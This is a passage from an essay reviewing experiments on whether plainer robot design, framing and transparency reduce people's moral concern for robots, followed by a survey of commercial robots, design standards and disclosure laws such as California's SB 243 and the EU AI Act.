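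Harming a robot can also change what people believe about it. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) repeated earlier experiments twice and confirmed the main result, that people thought a robot had more capacity for pain if they had seen someone harm it deliberately. They found no evidence that this effect was stronger for robots that could detect and simulate emotions, so leaving out those abilities might not weaken it. The harm also had a separate, opposing effect, making people see less of a mind in the robot.

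This effect may not extend to bomb-disposal robots, which get blown up in use, because it concerns deliberate harm to the robot and a roadside bomb is meant for people.

*Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* gives a philosophical reason to expect people to feel bad for robots whatever they believe about them. It argues that willing and intending are themselves experiences, so someone who sees a robot act on purpose already sees it as having experiences. But Prescott and Robillard point out that people credit robots with intentions more readily than with experience. Evidently, then, people quite often see a robot as acting on purpose without seeing it as able to suffer.

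For *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) recruited 442 American adults online, a sample roughly representative of the population. Each watched a video of one of three robots introducing itself. One robot looked human, one looked like a spider, and one was an obvious machine with a single eye, but all three spoke in the same voice. Participants then gave their own ideas of how people might treat such a robot well or badly in matters such as care, fairness, loyalty and liberty.

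Respondents in Banks's survey described many ways to treat a robot badly or well, including damaging its body, corrupting its information, recognising it as a person and worshipping it as a god. They could imagine such treatment even for the robot that was obviously a machine. But the survey asked them to imagine it, and people can describe wronging a robot without believing that robots can be wronged. Banks also noticed that even the accounts of good treatment were somewhat utilitarian. The answers show that the idea of wronging a robot makes sense to people, but not how many would give anything up to avoid doing it.

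### Giving something up for a robot

A safe version of Bryson's burning building scenario, in which someone must choose between a robot and a human, would make a good experiment. The closest study is a 2017 one by Fraune and colleagues, cited by Banks. Participants were less likely to inflict discomfort on robots in their own group than on humans outside that group.

This kind of result would count against even Bryson's permissive standard, because people who knew that the robots were machines let humans fare worse. It would count for less if the participants acted out of loyalty to their team rather than concern for the robots, which is possible because people favour their own side even for trivial reasons. The stakes were also presumably low, since no ethics committee would allow serious harm, and people may well choose differently when a human could die.

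Still, the result is more worrying for soldiers than for students, because a bomb-disposal robot always belongs to the operator's own group and local civilians are outside it. When Carpenter's interviewees compared their robots with their teammates, they were clearly willing to put their teammates first, but nobody asked them to choose between the robot and a stranger.

Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a different trade-off, which Marieke Wieringa tested in her doctoral research. Participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot for longer. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that in some of her experiments the robot also enlarged its eyes to look sad.

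This is better evidence of moral concern than a racing pulse or a few seconds of hesitation, because people gave up their own time. The main alternative explanation is that they wanted the noise to stop. Many people would do some boring work to get away from a car alarm without any concern for the alarm. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the robot an equally unpleasant sound that nobody associates with pain. Participants did say they felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed distressed, which people don't usually say about alarms, so the noise probably doesn't fully explain their choice. But neither account reports the number of participants or how much boredom they accepted, so it is hard to judge how strong their concern was.

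Wieringa's silent robot is encouraging for designers who want to follow Bryson, since a pitiful sound is easy to leave out. A second experiment is less encouraging. *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018) tested whether bystanders step in when someone abuses a robot, and varied how the robot reacted. Participants reported more distress when the robot briefly shut down after the abuse than when it reacted emotionally or did not react at all. Perhaps they thought that it had broken, or that someone would get into trouble. Whatever the reason, a shutdown is hard to design out, because almost any robot will stop working if someone hits it hard enough.

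## Experiments on whether plainer design reduces moral concern

Designers choose a robot's body, its voice and much of what buyers read about it. To measure how much these choices affect moral concern, researchers show different robots or descriptions to different groups of people and compare their responses.

Researchers often express the size of such a difference by dividing the gap between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the result is 0.4, a randomly chosen person shown the more lifelike robot has about a 61% chance of scoring higher than one shown the plainer robot. That chance would be 50% if design had no effect, and 71% if the result were 0.8, which psychologists usually call large. So even when design has a large effect, many people feel more for a plain robot than others feel for a lifelike one.

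### A spider, a pair of legs and a humanoid

For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 201 adults online and showed each one a video, about 35 seconds long, of people abusing a robot. The robot was a mechanical spider, a two-legged machine or a humanoid made by Unitree. Software tracked the viewers' faces through their webcams, and the viewers then rated their anger and guilt and answered open questions.

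Viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid reported more anger (averaging 4.19 and 4.12) than viewers of the spider (3.04). Both differences are about 0.6 standard deviations, so someone who saw either of the more lifelike robots would report more anger than someone who saw the spider about two times in three. The differences in guilt were smaller, with viewers of the two-legged robot averaging about 0.4 standard deviations above viewers of the spider, and viewers of the humanoid less than 0.3. Yang and colleagues describe both differences in guilt as significant, but in their own pairwise comparisons the difference between the humanoid and the spider is not significant at the usual threshold.

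Yang and colleagues put more weight on the facial expressions, which showed most anger for the two-legged robot. Viewers also found this robot the eeriest, which fits the "uncanny valley", the idea that machines that look almost human put people off. The researchers suggest that people react more strongly when a robot fits no familiar category. But the software counted only about 32 brief angry expressions among all 201 viewers, so at least five in six viewers showed none, and a few expressive people could have produced the difference. The ratings still suggest that making a robot creepy does not make people care less about it.

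The videos differed in more than the robot, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. In the spider video, a person pulled the robot's legs off one by one. In the other two, people kicked and shoved the robot and laughed at it. The spider suffered the worst damage but did not draw the most anger, perhaps because its treatment could pass for an engineering test. One viewer assumed that the point was to find out whether the robot could cope with shorter legs. The laughter made the other two videos hard to see as tests. A fairer experiment would have the same person kick each robot in the same way.

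Viewers' reasons also changed with the robot. People who saw the spider mostly discussed whether it could feel anything and whose property it was. Several thought breaking it was wasteful, and one pointed out that property law already protects robots. Some felt sorry for it but called their pity irrational. People who saw the two-legged robot talked about bullying, and many thought the abuse revealed something bad about the abusers, who might treat people the same way. Some viewers of the humanoid compared the abuse to torturing an animal, while others said a toaster shaped like a human is still a toaster. Yang and colleagues attribute the animal comparisons to the robot being "animal-like, four-legged", but elsewhere they describe the same robot as fully humanoid, so their explanation is doubtful.

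A viewer who condemns the character of someone in Bartneck and Keijsers's clips is not thereby showing moral concern for the robot. So some of the extra anger about the lifelike robots was probably anger at the people in the video, who behaved more like bullies than the person who dismantled the spider did. But not all of it was, since one viewer felt "awful for the robot" as well as ashamed of the human race.

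The shift in reasons is also relevant to the objection Bryson takes most seriously, that people who mistreat humanlike machines may go on to mistreat humans. Viewers raised this worry about all three robots, but it was much more prominent for the lifelike ones. That fits Danaher's view that the danger depends on how the robots look. If plainer robots give people fewer occasions to act out cruelty, designers have a reason to prefer them even if people's concern for the robots doesn't change.

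### Does moral outlook limit what design can do?

Designers can't choose their customers' moral views, so if those views determined who feels concern for a robot, plain design would not work on many people. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*. They appear to have used the same participants as the 2025 paper, since the sample size, average age and numbers of men and women are identical, so their paper adds a new analysis but does not replicate the earlier result.

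The researchers scored participants on how much more weight they gave to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, then divided them into a more and a less "progressive" half. The more progressive half were more willing to be physically close to the robot. However, the only difference in anger the researchers reported was between robots. They also found no significant interaction between robot and outlook, so they had no evidence that the robot's design mattered more to one half than to the other.

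This is only mildly good news for a designer who wants to follow Bryson, because a study of this size can easily miss a moderate interaction. The smallest group, less progressive people who saw the spider, had 33 members.

Participants' outlook did seem to affect how they argued. Among those who saw the spider, less progressive participants tended to say that it was just a machine, without arguing further. More progressive participants reached the same conclusion through reasoning, though one still felt hurt watching it. Among those who saw a more lifelike robot, the less progressive worried about decency, and roughly 40% of them favoured some form of legal protection. The more progressive often said that protection should depend on whether robots become sentient.

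Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's design determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, and that people's outlook determines how they reason about it. This is too simple, because some people pitied the spider, and the less progressive participants disagreed among themselves about the same lifelike robots. But if outlook mainly affects the arguments people give, it limits designers' influence on public debate more than their influence on people's reactions.

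### Which features draw the most concern

A mechanical spider differs from a humanoid in dozens of ways, so comparing them cannot show which feature a designer should leave out. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used a conjoint experiment to separate the effects of individual features. Each of 1,163 Americans read 13 pairs of written descriptions of "artificial beings" and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The researchers varied 11 features at random, showing each person seven of them, so they could estimate each feature's average effect across different combinations of the others.

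All 11 features affected which being participants wanted to spare. Acting on moral judgments had the largest effect. Participants were 23.7 percentage points more likely to want to spare a being that did this to a great extent than one that did not do it at all. Expressing emotions came next, at 22.1 points. Because participants always chose between two beings, this means they chose a very expressive being about 61% of the time and an unexpressive one about 39% of the time. Recognising emotions added 18.4 points, cooperating with humans 17.6, and having a humanlike body instead of no body 15.9.

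A robot needs some kind of body, so the more useful comparison is between a humanlike body and a robot-like one. The robot-like body added 6.6 points, about nine fewer than the humanlike body. On these figures, leaving out emotional expression would reduce concern more than leaving out the human shape. It would also limit the robot's usefulness less, since a robot may need legs to climb stairs but rarely needs to express sadness.

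Other features are harder to leave out. A useful tool cooperates with its user. Many tool robots also need some autonomy, which added 10.6 points, and robots won't last long unless they try to avoid damage, which added 12.2. Bryson accepted robots that avoid damage, as long as they did so without distress. The experiment therefore partly supports both Bryson and Gunkel. Designers can leave out several of the features that raise moral concern most, but a robot with only what it needs for its job still has some features that raise concern.

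Autonomy is a special case because the robot's apparent independence may be what matters. Ladak and colleagues mention an experiment in which children gave more moral consideration to a robot dog that appeared to move by itself than to one that a human controlled. If adults react the same way, they might feel less concern for a remote-controlled robot if they could see its controls and the person using them. This would not have helped with Scooby Doo, because its team already knew who was controlling it.

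An important limitation is that participants had to pick one of the two beings even if they thought harming either would be fine. The percentages therefore show which beings people would spare first, not how much concern they feel. The researchers also defined artificial beings broadly enough to include virtual copies of human brains, which may have made participants more generous than if they had pictured a robot vacuum. Finally, participants only read about these beings, and hearing one cry is a quite different experience.

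Four of the five strongest features concern how a being treats people. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening and give it moral consideration only if it means well, which would explain why acting on moral judgments matters so much. If so, a polite and helpful tool without a face might draw more concern than a rude one with a face. Designers are unlikely to use this finding, though, because people don't want rude tools.

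### Describing a robot as a worker or a companion

Companies can change how they describe a robot much more cheaply than they can change its body. *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (Wang and Krumhuber, 2018) asked 151 people in London libraries and cafés to read about four robots and rate each one's capacity for emotion from 0 to 100. One group read that the robots would do jobs such as helping customers in a shop, another read that they would do things like keeping lonely people company, and a third read only about the robots' abilities.

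The companion robots averaged 25.9 for emotion and the commercial robots 13.5, a standardised difference of about 0.7. The robots with no stated purpose scored 11.6, which was not reliably different from the commercial robots' score. All three kinds got similar ratings for thinking. The same pattern appeared with 50 more people and again with 172 people who also saw pictures of the robots.

People apparently assume that a robot is for work unless told otherwise, so a manufacturer gains little by stressing this. It does better by not advertising the robot as a companion. This matters most for robots that could be sold as either, such as a household assistant that reminds people to take their pills and can also chat.

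To measure moral concern as well as perceived emotion, Wang and Krumhuber also gave 110 people a dilemma. Participants imagined that an electromagnetic wave was about to hit four robots, only three of which could be moved to a shielded room, and rated how willing they were to sacrifice each one. Ratings averaged 2.95 for a robot of high social value, 3.60 for one of high economic value, and about 5.5 for both kinds of low-value robot. Whether a robot was valuable affected the ratings much more than whether it was a companion or a worker.

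People also protect valuable property, so a large part of this result may not reflect moral concern. The preference for the companion is also ambiguous, because someone who saves a robot that keeps lonely people company may be thinking of those people. Participants did expect the valuable companion to feel more pain and sadness than the other robots, and the more emotion they saw in a robot, the less willing they were to sacrifice it, though this correlation was modest (about −0.33). In the first experiment, the change in description roughly halved the emotion people saw in a robot but had much less effect on whom they would sacrifice.

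### Giving a toy a story

Names and life stories are another kind of framing, or how someone describes a robot to people before or while they deal with it. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to look at a Hexbug Nano, a small insect-like toy, and then hit it with a mallet. They timed how long each person hesitated.

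A third of the participants first read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly and easily distracted, and had red as his favourite colour. Another third read about a nameless "object" that had been moving around the laboratory for months, had got out of the building the week before and had behaved oddly ever since. The rest read nothing. The average hesitation was 5.4 seconds for Frank, 6.1 seconds for the nameless object and 3.5 seconds for the toy with no story.

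People who read a story waited longer than people who read none, but for each story the difference only just reached statistical significance, even on a one-sided test. For Frank, the reported statistics imply about a 62% chance that someone who had read the story waited longer than someone who had read nothing, which is roughly equivalent to a standardised difference of 0.4.

The effect of reading a story depended on whether the toy was moving. When it lay still, people who had read either story waited 6.5 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for people who had read nothing. When it had been moving, the figures were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, and the difference could easily have been chance. Movement by itself made no reliable difference either, which is surprising because psychologists since Heider and Simmel have emphasized its importance. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants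 disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements disappointed people after the story. In either case, the result may not apply to robots that move in more interesting ways.

Darling and colleagues found some evidence that sympathy contributed to participants' hesitation. On a standard questionnaire about how readily people feel compassion, those who scored in the upper half waited 6.4 seconds and those in the lower half 3.6. Among participants who saw the toy lying still, more compassionate people hesitated longer if they had read a story, but not if they hadn't. Hesitation can also be a sign of surprise, as Horstmann and colleagues' experiment with Nao showed, and being handed a mallet just after reading a whimsical story is surprising. But surprise alone probably doesn't explain these results, because it is hard to see why compassionate people would have been more surprised.

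A designer who follows Bryson can easily avoid calling a robot Frank. The nameless object is a bigger problem, because no marketer would have to invent any part of its story. As Arnold and Scheutz observed, any robot in use soon acquires a history, so a manufacturer can choose not to supply a story at the start but can't stop one from developing.

### A description that stopped working

*A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020) tested whether framing still works when people meet the robot it describes. In one of the initial online experiments, 77 people saw a picture of the humanoid robot Nao with a text suggesting that it had either a lot of mind or very little. Those who read the first text attributed more mind to the robot. The standardised difference was 0.76, which means that someone who had read the first text would give a higher rating than someone who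 had read the second about 70% of the time. In another, 62 people watched videos of Nao behaving either sociably or unsociably. The sociable version said "we", waved, varied its phrases and looked at its partner. The difference in attributed mind was similar, at 0.82.

The researchers then combined the two texts with the two kinds of behaviour and had 99 people play a puzzle game with a real Nao at Uppsala University in Sweden. This time, neither the text nor the behaviour significantly affected how much mind people saw in the robot or how much moral concern they had for it. On a 30-item questionnaire measuring moral concern, people who had read the text suggesting a lot of mind scored 5.13, and those who had read the other text scored 5.12. The unsociable robot drew slightly more concern than the sociable one, at 5.17 compared with 5.08.

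Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that a paragraph people read beforehand counts for less in a real encounter because they have many other things to go on. This is plausible, since a person who has spent several minutes watching a small humanoid appear to think about its next move has better evidence about it than a text provides. If they are right, the online experiments on descriptions, including Wang and Krumhuber's, probably exaggerate what a company can achieve by choosing its words carefully.

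The evidence that the effect disappears with a real robot is weaker than it looks. The differences in perceived mind went the same way as in the online experiments, but were only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which the study was too small to detect reliably. When the researchers compared the online and real settings directly, they found no significant difference. The results for moral concern are clearer because the averages were almost identical, but a modest effect is still possible. The online experiments did not measure moral concern, so nobody knows whether the texts and videos would have changed it there.

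Every participant in Uppsala also met the same robot, which had a head, two eyes and two arms. Calling a humanoid a machine may do little if everything about it suggests otherwise. A plain description might work better on a robot that also looks plain, but none of these experiments tested that combination. Darling and colleagues did find that the way they described a physical toy affected how people responded to it, but their participants watched the toy rather than playing a game with it.

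### Emotional display over four weeks

Almost all these experiments finished within half an hour. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) followed people for four weeks. They took Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, to two retirement villages in England, where it told residents about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Fourteen people aged 61 to 90 completed all eight sessions.

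For ten of the fourteen participants, Pepper showed emotions in four consecutive sessions and none in the other four, and the order varied from person to person. To show emotion, it spoke faster and in a higher voice for happy topics, lowered its head for sad ones, and changed how widely it moved its arms. The remaining four participants met only the unemotional version.

Participants' attachment to Pepper, measured by questionnaire, was mostly low to medium. It did not change significantly over the four weeks or differ significantly according to whether Pepper had just been showing emotions. However, people who met both the emotional and unemotional versions agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper" than people who met only the unemotional one, and they saw the robot as more of a social being. Two people in the group that met both versions were strongly attached at every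 measurement, whichever version they had just met.

The study is too small to show that emotional display makes no difference. One group had four people, so only a huge effect would have been visible, and among so many questions a few differences will appear by chance. Van Maris and colleagues also kept the emotions mild on purpose. Pepper never begged or said that it was frightened, and pleading changed people's decisions in the experiment with Nao. The sessions lasted between five and eight minutes, so each person spent about an hour with the robot in total, less than some Roomba owners spend with theirs in a week.

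The questionnaire also seems to have missed some people's attachment. At the end, four people said they would miss Pepper, and two of them had scored low on attachment. People may only discover what they feel about a robot when it goes away, as the funerals for bomb-disposal robots suggest. The study included no question about whether it would be wrong to harm Pepper, so it measured attachment and not moral concern.

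### Letting people see how a robot works

Bryson has also helped test her own recommendation that robots be transparent, meaning that people can see how a robot decides what to do. In *Improving robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) gave some observers a simple live display of a robot's decision-making while they watched the robot on video or in person. People who saw the display understood the robot's behaviour much better than those who did not.

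In one condition, however, people who understood the robot better were also more likely to say that it was thinking. This is plausible, since someone who sees a robot bump into a wall and turn round may assume that it is a wind-up toy, but a display that shows it choosing between goals makes it look more sophisticated. Ladak and colleagues mention another experiment in which people who knew about an AI's program saw slightly more mind in it. In their own experiment, describing a being's program as very complex made people about nine percentage points more likely to spare it.

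So transparency may correct one mistake and encourage another. Bryson could reply that a robot that selects goals does think in some sense, and that she never asked people to believe otherwise. She cares whether they conclude that it can suffer or that they owe it something. Their use of the word "thinking" doesn't show that they have concluded either, since people often say that a computer is thinking when it is slow to load a page. The experiment measured understanding, and whether better understanding reduces moral concern remains an open question.

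A visual display does not help someone who is busy or cannot see it, so Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot announce its decisions aloud. People understood the robot about as well as they did with the display. But a talking robot may also trigger the social habits that designers were trying to avoid. A robot that mutters to itself sounds rather endearing, so a manufacturer that wants transparency without that appeal should probably use a screen where it can.

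### How large the reductions are

The table lists the main results. The last column matters because a difference that people show after half a minute may be gone after six months.

| Design choice | Measured difference | Contact with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanical spider instead of a two-legged or humanoid robot | Anger at abuse lower by about 0.6 standard deviations (Yang and colleagues) | A 35-second video |
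| No emotional expression | Chosen as the worse one to harm 39% of the time instead of 61% (Ladak and colleagues) | A written description |
| Mild emotional display removed | No reliable difference in overall attachment; moral concern not measured (van Maris and colleagues) | About an hour over four weeks |
| Commercial purpose instead of companionship | Perceived emotion roughly halved; a smaller difference in willingness to sacrifice the robot (Wang and Krumhuber) | A written description |
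| No name or story | Hesitation of 3.5 seconds instead of 5.4 to 6.1 (Darling and colleagues) | A few minutes with a toy |
| A text suggesting little mind | No reliable difference in moral concern (Wallkötter and colleagues) | One game with a real robot |
| A live display of decisions | Better understanding; effect on moral concern unknown (Wortham and colleagues) | Watching a robot on video or in person |

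Plain design therefore meets the modest standard of success, at least at first sight. The best-supported choices are to leave out emotional expression and humanlike bodies, and where researchers found an effect, it was usually moderate. Leaving out pleas for mercy probably makes more difference than any of these, judging by the experiment with Nao. None of the effects is large enough to satisfy someone who wants people to feel nothing. Adding the effects together would also be a mistake, because if a robot already has no face and expresses no emotion, removing its name may reduce people's concern only slightly further.

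None of these experiments had people live with a plain or a lifelike version of the same robot for months and then decide what to do when it was in danger. Over that time, the difference in concern could shrink, because the lifelike robot's charm may wear off, as it did for many Roomba owners, while owners of the plain one may grow attached to it as it gets dented and they gather stories about it. The difference could also grow, if seeing a face every day makes owners more attached. Researchers could test this by repeating the six-month Roomba studies with two versions of one robot, identical except that one has a voice and a pair of eyes. At the end, they could offer each household a newer model in exchange for the old one, and tell half of them that the old one would be crushed.

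## Restraint in products, standards and law

A company choosing between those two versions of a robot would also ask which sells better. In late 2026 it is hard to find a maker that leaves off the eyes for Bryson's reasons, although several build fairly plain robots for other reasons.

### Why companies build humanoids

The average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. Most humanoids still go to entertainment, data collection and research, which the research firm Counterpoint found accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. The company 1X is taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, NEO will arrive with only basic autonomy,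 and owners can book remote supervision for harder tasks.

Makers usually justify the human form by pointing out that buildings and tools suit human bodies. In BGR's *Will Humanoid Robots Take Over Your Smart Home?*, the robot maker Neura gives this reason and denies that the aim is to make robots feel familiar. This justifies arms that can reach a kitchen shelf, but not a complete human body. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, builds a two-metre robot that rolls on a wheeled pedestal and uses jointed arms and pincers to open the door to couriers. Matic, which makes a robot vacuum, plans a household assistant on wheels. In *The Humanoid Robot Delusion*, Dotan (2026) tells readers to picture R2-D2 rather than C-3PO, Danaher's example of a troubling servant.

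Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, and most of them look nothing like people. BMW did try a humanoid for ten months at a plant in South Carolina, where it positioned sheet-metal parts for welding. But BMW reported adding safety barriers and partitions for the pilot, so even a human-shaped robot required changes to a workplace built for humans.

Training data are another reason to copy the human body. Figure, the company that made BMW's humanoid, tested its robots on chores such as folding towels in 30 homes they had never been in. The robots completed 56% of the trials after training on a large dataset of human behaviour, and 9% without it. Such data are presumably easier to use if the robot has limbs like a person's. But this too is an argument only for arms and hands, since a robot can learn these chores without a humanlike face.

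The need for data also gives companies a motive to make robots likeable. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, 1X founder Bernt Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy the NEO robot in 2026 supply data from their homes to help the company improve the robot. Sharing is voluntary, so 1X needs owners who are happy to have the robot around while it collects data in their homes.

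Some features are hard to classify. NEO has a soft body in a knitted suit, which 1X says makes contact with people safer. That is a functional reason, but the suit probably also makes the robot nicer to hug. NEO also has rings of light where its ears would be, which change colour when a 1X employee is operating it. Bryson wanted transparency to show people that there is nobody inside the robot, whereas the colour change shows that somebody is looking out through its cameras.

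### Faces that help to sell

A rough test of whether a feature serves a robot's function or its sales is whether the robot would do its job worse without it. BellaBot, a restaurant robot from the Chinese company Pudu, carries plates on a stack of trays. It also has a cat's face on a screen, and it acts annoyed if a customer strokes its ears for too long. It could carry plates without the face or the show of annoyance. The face may help a little by persuading diners to get out of the way, but an arrow and a polite tone could probably do that too.

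The same test gives a different result for companion robots. The Japanese company Groove X sells Lovot, a wheeled robot that has large eyes and a warm body and does no housework. Casio sells a small furry robot pet called Moflin. If their makers removed everything that draws affection, there would be nothing left to buy. Robot asceticism would therefore mean the end of Groove X's business, while the maker of BellaBot would only have to give up some decoration. Affection can also be useful. According to Market Business News, a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots in later life, covering emotional support as well as physical help, reported benefits for depression and quality of life but also concerns about usability and safety.

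Even a maker of restaurant robots who agreed with Bryson might not want to be the first to leave faces off. Suppose two companies sell equally good robots and one adds a cat's face. If diners photograph it and come back with their children, restaurants will order that one. The other company can then add a face too, leaving both companies paying for faces and neither with an advantage. Both might have preferred that neither robot had a face, but neither company can achieve that by abstaining alone. A rule that bound both would solve the problem.

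This argument assumes that faces sell robots, but the evidence for that is weaker than one might expect. Roomba enthusiasts forgave breakdowns, which is worth money to a manufacturer. But some of the most charming robots sold have bankrupted their makers or outlived them. That doesn't prove that plain robots are more profitable, since iRobot, which made the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. The pressure to add a face probably also depends on the buyer, since an army ordering bomb-disposal robots has no reason to pay for one.

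### When the company stops supporting the robot

Sony sold its robot dog Aibo from 1999 to 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. Owners turned to A-Fun, a repair company whose staff included former Sony engineers. New parts were no longer available, so the engineers took parts from Aibos that were beyond repair. Before they removed the parts, a Buddhist temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, held funerals for these robots, sometimes for more than a hundred at once.

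The owners were clearly attached to their robots, and some paid more for repairs than would be sensible for an old toy. It is less clear that they felt moral concern for them. Japanese temples also hold services for worn-out needles and dolls, and the people who attend do not think a needle can suffer. The owners also let engineers dismantle the broken robots for parts, much as families agree to organ donation, so the funeral may have been a way to make that practical decision easier.

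Jibo, a talking table-top robot with a round head, sold for $899. Its company failed in 2018, and in early 2019 the robot told owners that its servers would soon be turned off. It thanked them for having it around and asked them to tell the robots of the future that it said hello. An email could have given owners the same information. Arnold and Scheutz advise that a robot should avoid the first person when it reports damage, and their advice seems to apply even more strongly when a robot announces its own shutdown.

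Moxie's case was worse because its owners were children. The American company Embodied sold the robot for $799 as a companion for children aged roughly five to ten, and it depended on a language model in the cloud. In December 2024 Embodied ran out of money and announced that the robots would soon stop working. It told most customers that it could not give refunds, and it sent parents a letter to help them explain the loss. It later released software that let technically able families run the robot from a computer at home.

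Moxie shows a weakness in Bryson's rule about backups. A backup on a server lasts only as long as somebody pays for the server, and in these cases the company failed before the robots wore out. A backup protects the owner only if she can keep a copy herself or move it to another company's machine.

On Bryson's view, none of the three companies owed anything to the robots. Their obligations to customers were mostly contractual, and a bankrupt company can seldom meet even those. But they had designed their products to form bonds, and it seems fair to expect such a company to plan for the end of those bonds, for example by giving months of notice and preparing the home software before launch. This duty would be to the child, so one can accept it without thinking that Moxie was a moral patient.

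### The British principles of robotics

Rules for makers predate most of these products. In September 2010 two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science to discuss robots. They drafted five rules for designers, builders and users, and published them online the next year. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the rules with a commentary. The fourth rule is that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent.

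The rule allows companion robots. In the commentary, Boden and colleagues described comfort for people who can't keep pets, which robot toys could provide, as one of the great promises of robotics. They objected to a manufacturer then taking advantage of an owner's attachment, for example by claiming that the robot has needs that cost money to meet. They wanted anyone who owns or meets a robot to be able to "lift the curtain" and find out what it is, perhaps through a bar code or a public register. They found this rule the hardest of the five to phrase.

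As written, the rule is permissive. A company can sell expensive outfits for a robot pet to a healthy adult who knows exactly how the robot works, because it has deceived nobody and the customer is not especially vulnerable. The rules were also written to inform debate and were never law.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, says the fourth principle should keep people from investing too much in a robot, to the point of, for example, hiring a house sitter so that it won't be lonely. The Swiss woman who phoned researchers about lending her Roomba to a neighbour came close to this, even though the Roomba was a plastic disc and nobody had hidden from her that it was a machine.

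Some roboticists object that their robots need deception to work, since a robot meant to relieve loneliness has to seem like company. Bryson replies that this is a question for experiments. She doubts that emotional engagement requires deception, because people get deeply involved with fictional characters and with objects that obviously have no thoughts. This is a good reply to the roboticists, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that honesty will produce restraint. If people can become attached without being deceived, a ban on deception will leave much of the attachment in place. *Vulnerable users* (2017) also discusses whether the fourth principle is right about the relationship between people and robots, and about what robots are.

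Bryson acknowledges that the principles do not go as far as her own view that no legally manufactured robot should be like a person. By her account, the academics at the meeting agreed that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma. But the research council had called the meeting because it feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, so the meeting was unlikely to recommend a ban on friendly robots.

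### Standards that ask designers to think

BS 8611, a British standard on the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, draws on the principles. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, explain that it lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction and anthropomorphism, with advice on reducing each. Designers are supposed to check for these hazards as engineers check for physical ones, such as sharp edges.

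Winfield and colleagues apply this approach to RoboTed, an imaginary talking teddy bear. A child might believe that the bear has feelings for her, so they suggest that it never say things like "I like you". She might also play with it obsessively, so they suggest a function that makes the bear need to sleep. The second suggestion seems to work against the first, because a bear that gets sleepy sounds more alive than one that switches off after an hour.

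Their other example, Purrble, is a real plush toy that helps children calm down. It has a vibrating heartbeat that races when it is "anxious" and slows when a child strokes it. It contains little more than a counter, which might go up by one point for a stroke on the back and down by twenty if someone turns the toy upside down, and children imagine the rest. Winfield and colleagues note the risk that children will feel compelled to look after it. But Purrble works by making a child want to soothe it, and she calms herself in the process. Applying robot asceticism strictly would mean giving up that benefit, whereas the standard lets designers weigh it against the risk.

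A standard of this kind cannot do much about competition between makers. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* cites the standard's foreword, which says that the document is guidance and that nobody can claim to comply with it. A restrained company therefore could not advertise its restraint by citing the standard. BSI (2023), which publishes the standard, describes the current edition as guidance too. That edition covers industrial, service, medical and personal care robots, and was revised to make ethical risks easier to identify.

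The engineering association IEEE goes into more detail about simulated feeling in its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), which gives guidance on machines that imitate aspects of human empathy. IEEE says the standard covers any system that can detect, respond to or simulate emotions, so it should apply to a robot that pretends to be sad.

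A related document, IEEE 7014.1, followed in February 2026, with 29 recommendations for AI companions and assistants built on general-purpose AI. According to Emotional AI Lab's summary, *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, designers should be honest that the product is a machine, should not blur the difference between performing care and feeling it, and should not use flattery to keep people talking. These recommendations are closer to Bryson's position than BS 8611 is, but they too are based on the assumption that companies will go on building companions. They are also voluntary, although a court could use them as evidence of what a reasonable designer would have done.

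### Laws that require disclosure

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human.

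The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that people can talk to in ordinary language, gives humanlike responses, and can meet someone's social needs over many conversations. It does not mention robots, but one like Moxie would probably have counted. Lovot and Paro probably do not, because they don't hold conversations, though both are designed to attract at least as much affection as a chatbot. The law also exempts smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions.

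The European Union has a broader disclosure duty. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know it is AI. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, breaking Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission (2026) published guidelines shortly before the duty took effect. They are not binding, but they list humanoid robots and robotic companion pets among the systems covered.

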